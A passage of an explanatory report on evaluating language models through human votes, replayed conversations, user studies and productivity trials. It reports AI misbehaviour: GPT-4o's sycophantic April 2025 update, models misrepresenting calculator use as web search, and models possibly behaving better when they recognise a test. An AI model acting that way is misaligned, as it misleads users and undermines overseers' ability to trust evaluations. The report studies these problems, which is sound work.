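| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because the content that makes an answer longer sometimes also makes it better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step. The researchers only analyzed existing votes, and separating the effect of length from that of content would require an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same. Arena later extended the method to emoji and positive tone, with the same limitation.

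Adjusting for style also can't show that a short, plain answer is wrong. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When judges gave separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities, model judges got better at noticing errors, but crowd workers' ratings did not improve significantly.

These preferences can carry over into training. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that reward models favor lists, links, bold text and emoji, and that biasing less than 1 percent of the training data is enough to produce a strong preference.

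Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked coding and other agents by what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, complains or asks for another try. These signals need as much checking as votes do. One originally measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge.

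### Publishing the best of many private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many versions and release the one with the highest score. Because ratings vary partly by chance, the highest of several is likely to overstate how good that version is.

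To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in the paper puts the gain at 100 points for only 10 versions.

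Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. It also objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, choosing among 50 identical versions gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that this gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive, and that using a benchmark to choose a version that really is better is legitimate.

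The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their figures. The copies' margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. If more votes reduced the standard error to 5, the excess would be about 10 points, close to Arena's estimate. A 20-point lead means winning only 53 percent of comparisons, but it could move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

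New votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version whose style visitors like most. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows that the tested model can differ greatly from the released one. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the publicly released version separately.

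Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies get more data from Chatbot Arena. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. To measure how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, replacing part of the usual training data with conversations from Arena. They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from Arena, where GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

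| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena points out that no person voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning the models had learned the quirks of one test. But, as with the Flan Collection, MMLU can't show whether the models had become better at open-ended requests. Training on people's requests had helped InstructGPT, so the gains may be real. A test on conversations from another website would have better distinguished the two explanations.

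Arena denied favoring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit private versions and publish every score. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Developers can still test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw them. Once a tested model becomes public, however, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes come in.

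### Real requests without live votes

Votes take time to collect, and nobody can repeat the same test on a new model. *WildBench* (2024) keeps real requests but replaces the voters with a model judge. The researchers chose its 1,024 tasks from more than a million WildChat conversations. They looked for varied and difficult requests, often with several conditions to meet, and reviewed the final selection by hand. They contrast their selection with AlpacaEval, which has about 20 requests for recipes.

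Each task has a checklist for the judge, drafted by language models. For a request to write the note to Sam, the judge might check whether the note identifies the noise, includes a request for a specific change and is polite. Unlike HealthBench's criteria, the items carry no points, but the judge considers them before giving the answer an overall score or comparing it with answers from three other models. In the comparisons, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is much longer, which reduces the reward for length.

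For leading models, *WildBench*'s comparison scores had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ratings and its individual scores 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. So a fixed set of real requests can reproduce much of Arena's ranking with much less effort. But agreement with Arena is good evidence of usefulness only to the extent that Arena's votes are, and a judge that favored polished answers, as voters do, would agree with them more. Like HealthBench, *WildBench* deliberately overrepresents hard requests.

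### Replaying conversations with a new model

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, a developer needs ordinary requests in their real proportions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to get them from past conversations. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for problems such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the predictions were.

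OpenAI tested the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, tracking 20 kinds of misbehavior. Its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the method with tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Where a rate later changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for those tests.

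However, simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was surprisingly accurate for GPT-5.4, about as accurate overall as the much more complex method of replaying. Replaying was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, although it was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds that changed a lot.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. The method was more useful for the earlier GPT-5.1, because checking the replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

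Models also seem to treat replayed conversations as real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them and 5.4 percent of genuine conversations as tests, but almost all tasks in some traditional evaluations. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a user.

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on a representative sample of WildChat conversations, rather than selecting difficult ones as *WildBench* had. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. That may still be accurate enough for an outside group to notice a large change.

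Anthropic uses replays to test whether a new model can correct an older one's mistakes. In one test, Claude continues conversations in which users described suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles and older Claude models sometimes responded poorly. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes changing direction harder. In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar stress test on conversations about personal guidance to check whether Claude gives in when users push back or tell only their side of a dispute.

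All these tests stop before the user reacts. OpenAI's version generates a single reply, so it can't show whether the user follows bad advice or loses patience. It also misses behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the old conversations may not resemble what people will ask a more capable model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI was updating its GPT-4o model every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

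OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward signal, but made-up numbers show how a new signal can change which answer a model is rewarded for. Suppose a user with no savings wants to quit a job to sell candles. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a tenth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.67 to 0.54. If it has three tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.61.

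OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Besides adding the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed.

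Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of people on the old version. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline results and user data than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

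The trial with users was a poor check on the new training signal because both relied largely on whether people liked an answer at the time. A flattering answer that gets a thumbs-up during training will probably get one in the trial too. Stiennon and colleagues had detected over-optimization in their summarizer by showing its output to people who hadn't supplied the reward. Replaying old conversations might have exposed the change in GPT-4o, but only if OpenAI had also looked for flattery in the replies.

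OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the update was clearly causing problems, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce them. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. The company admitted it had underestimated how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where agreement can do the most harm.

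In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if people eventually regret following flattering advice, but a user who never learns that the advice was bad could remain satisfied for years. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

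## Measuring people and model together: ChatBench, simulated users and a trial with programmers

Users seemed to like the GPT-4o update, but a rating of whether someone liked an answer doesn't measure what they managed to do with it. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how much a system adds to what people can do. To do that, researchers have to give people a task, let some of them use a model, and score what everyone produces.

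### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. The questions cover mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. Participants had to send at least one message to an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, before answering, but could write whatever they liked.

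Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. About half tried each of the nine alone first, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without help. The others went straight to the chatbot, as people normally do. The main study had 650 crowd workers, who earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Together with two pilot studies, it produced 7,148 answers from people working alone and 7,336 conversations.

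The researchers also tested the models alone, collecting 50 answers to each question with each of two methods. In the usual method, the model must reply with only the letter of an option. In the more realistic method, it answers freely and GPT-4o identifies which option it chose. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the letter-only scores differed from people's scores with the chatbot by 21 points on average, while the free-answer scores differed by 10. The answer format therefore accounted for about half of the gap.

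The gap between the two models shrank when people used them. Working alone with free-text answers, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. People who went straight to GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than those who went straight to Llama, and the gap was 5 points among people who had tried the question first. A developer who needs a small model that runs on a phone might accept a loss of 5 points but not 25.

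A model's accuracy alone also poorly predicted people's accuracy with it on individual questions, with a correlation of about 0.45. If people with the chatbot had done just as well as the model alone, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, short of 1 only because of random variation. Accounting for people's accuracy without help raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether they had tried the question first.

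Only 34 percent of conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. One question was which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A user who types "what rounds to 500?" may get a correct explanation but still has to work out that the answer is 559.

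Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36 percent of these conversations, so most of the people hadn't ignored good advice. In 69 percent of the conversations, the user's first real message did not closely copy the question, and it often left out something important.

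People also corrected the models' mistakes, sometimes reaching the right answer on questions that the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these successes, the model had given them the right answer during the conversation. Some of the others may have been lucky guesses, since there were only four options. When people tried a question before using the chatbot, its help corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and made 10 percent of their right answers wrong.

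The participants answered somebody else's questions for 10 cents each. A student with an exam the next day might describe the problem more carefully or question the answer for longer. The study also provides little evidence about writing or advice, where there are no answer options to choose from.

### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is slow, so many benchmarks use a language model to play the user. Chang and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o a question and telling it to chat with another model until it had an answer. They then fine-tuned this simulated user on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on the test questions correlated with the accuracy of real people using the chatbot.

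| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tested alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated user predicted people's results worse than testing the chatbot alone did. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their accuracy. Fine-tuning helped, but for Llama the simulated user was still only slightly better than testing the chatbot alone.

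*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. A language model normally plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. A program then checks the company's final database against the expected one, which serves as the reference answer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

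The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models playing the customer were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They gave all the details at once and seldom complained. The table compares human customers with customers played by GPT-4o.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
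| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each such feature, Zhou and colleagues calculate a similarity from the simulator's rate M and the people's rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A feature scores 100 when simulated and real customers show it at equal rates. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The researchers average these scores within four groups, then combine the averages with measures of how well the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored no higher than 67.2. Telling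 GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also rated the agent generously. GPT-5.1 rated it much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. People also judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may be wrong in these cases, because a customer may not notice that the agent booked the wrong fare. Some of τ-bench's tasks and checks are also known to be faulty.

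Zhou and colleagues still defend simulators as a fast and repeatable way to compare many agents. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and checking whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Vague and changing requests

Some researchers write difficult user behavior into the test instead of relying on a simulator to produce it. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUT-Bench, in which an agent uses software tools to complete tasks such as booking a room. Language models wrote each of the 234 tasks in seven versions, one that is clear and cooperative and six that each have a particular problem. The table gives the average success rate of five leading commercial models.

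| User's behavior | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clear and cooperative | 42.9% |
| Switches to side goals | 39.3% |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Refers to options that don't exist | 31.8% |
| Leaves out necessary details | 23.5% |

Vague requests cut the success rate almost in half, while rudeness made fairly little difference. But RUT-Bench gives each kind of behavior equal weight, and most real requests are less difficult. When GPT-5.4 sorted 1,000 WildChat conversations into the seven categories, only 22.6 percent had any of the problems. As an agent, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 44.0 percent of the clear requests and 24.8 percent of the vague ones. If 22.6 percent of all requests were vague and the rest clear, its success rate would be 39.7 percent, about 4 points lower than on clear requests alone. Most WildChat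 users were not giving orders to agents, so the mix of requests that agents receive could be different.

The scoring may also exaggerate the harm. To pass, an agent must make every essential tool call on a reference list, in a permitted order, and end with the right result. Yang and colleagues describe agents that stop and wait for clarification as overcautious, because the missing details can be inferred, but a real customer might prefer a question to a wrong booking.

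*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations that follow patterns in real user logs. Each conversation contains four tasks with reference tool calls that people checked. None of 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15 percent of conversations. This low figure partly reflects the requirement to get all four tasks right. The best model got 61 percent of single tasks right, and if each task had an independent 61 percent chance of success, all four would succeed 14 percent of the time.

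The best model's accuracy fell from 78 percent on the first task in a conversation to 50 percent on the fourth. Later requests depend more on what the user said earlier. Accuracy also fell, by as much as 30 percent, as users moved more often between giving tasks, answering questions and chatting.

RUT-Bench's leading models handled changes of goal much better, but its conversations are short, averaging fewer than two user messages, and the side goals interrupt an otherwise clear request. Recovering details from a long conversation is probably harder than handling the change of subject itself. The WildToolBench results come from models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may do better. Neither benchmark includes a real user who could notice and correct a mistake, as some ChatBench participants did.

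### METR's trial with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of people working with AI. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

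Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Because the flip came after the list, the programmers couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into more pieces. Random assignment also made the tasks done with and without AI equally difficult on average. When AI was allowed, programmers could choose whether to use it, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

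The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Most of their code went through the project's normal review, and their times include any changes that reviewers requested. The researchers measured:

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

| Source | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% |
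| Programmers' prediction | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers believed AI had shortened their work by an amount that would cut a two-hour task to 96 minutes, but the measured average implies that the task would take 143 minutes with AI. Their predictions for single tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, so they could judge difficulty, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This error matters for the many evaluations that ask users whether a tool helped them.

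The raw averages differed by even more, 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the programmers' predictions to correct for this. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown could have been very small.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help. Many ChatBench participants, by contrast, could not answer the harder questions alone.

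Becker and colleagues stress that AI could speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects, and that better tools could have helped even these programmers. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would conclude from the result that AI tools are useless in general. The small number of programmers also limits the conclusion. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent and finds the data compatible with a large effect in either direction. It still calls the trial the best available evidence on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

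### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why its results are unreliable. The estimates now point to a speedup, though both intervals include zero:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
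|---|---|---|
| Original programmers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then, many programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

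Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of their tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If the programmer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial will measure no speedup. METR (2026) therefore thinks that its figures probably understate the benefit, and that the programmers were gaining more from AI than in early 2025. METR had also cut the programmers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection bias worse.

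Some of the programmers who stayed were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long a single task took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Each participant had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The figure comes from a single task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

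### Cost and cheaper alternatives

The programmers in the first trial worked for about 490 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to around $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. The trial covered 246 tasks and tested tools that programmers were soon replacing. METR (2026) expects such trials to become even more expensive, because tasks chosen for work with AI will take longer and longer to do without it.

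Some studies of this kind cost less. ChatBench's main study paid its 650 participants at most a little over $4,000 in total. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having engineers use each new model on about 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI, for roughly $10,000 per model. Tests with specialists could cost ten times as much. The researchers would estimate how long the tasks take without AI instead of having people do them unaided. An error in that estimate would distort the calculated speedup over unaided work, but it would cancel out when comparing two models on the same tasks.

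Records of ordinary work are even easier to collect. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A model judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person, but METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity is much lower.

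Surveys can reach more people. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, and the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because a researcher might, for example, use AI to build in an hour a data display that would once have taken a week but that nobody much needed. The trial with programmers gives a reason to distrust the answers about both speed and value, since its participants overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

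Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard about a comparison created by an outside event rather than a trial. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of the affected programmers went back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which projects merged their work barely changed, whereas a large increase had followed when programmers first started using a coding agent.

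This doesn't contradict METR's fixed-task result. A stronger model may speed up coding without speeding up code review, and the number of merged changes doesn't measure their value. The programmers may also have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 returned.

Becker and colleagues (2025) argue for field experiments like theirs, rather than forecasts and surveys alone, because experts and programmers had greatly overestimated how useful AI would be. METR presents its survey as a complement to trials, benchmarks and data from everyday use, which each have different weaknesses. Benchmarks are easy to repeat but may overstate what AI does in practice. Data from everyday use cover far more tasks, but the people who choose a tool differ from those who don't. Random assignment solves this selection problem, as long as people are willing to accept either assignment.
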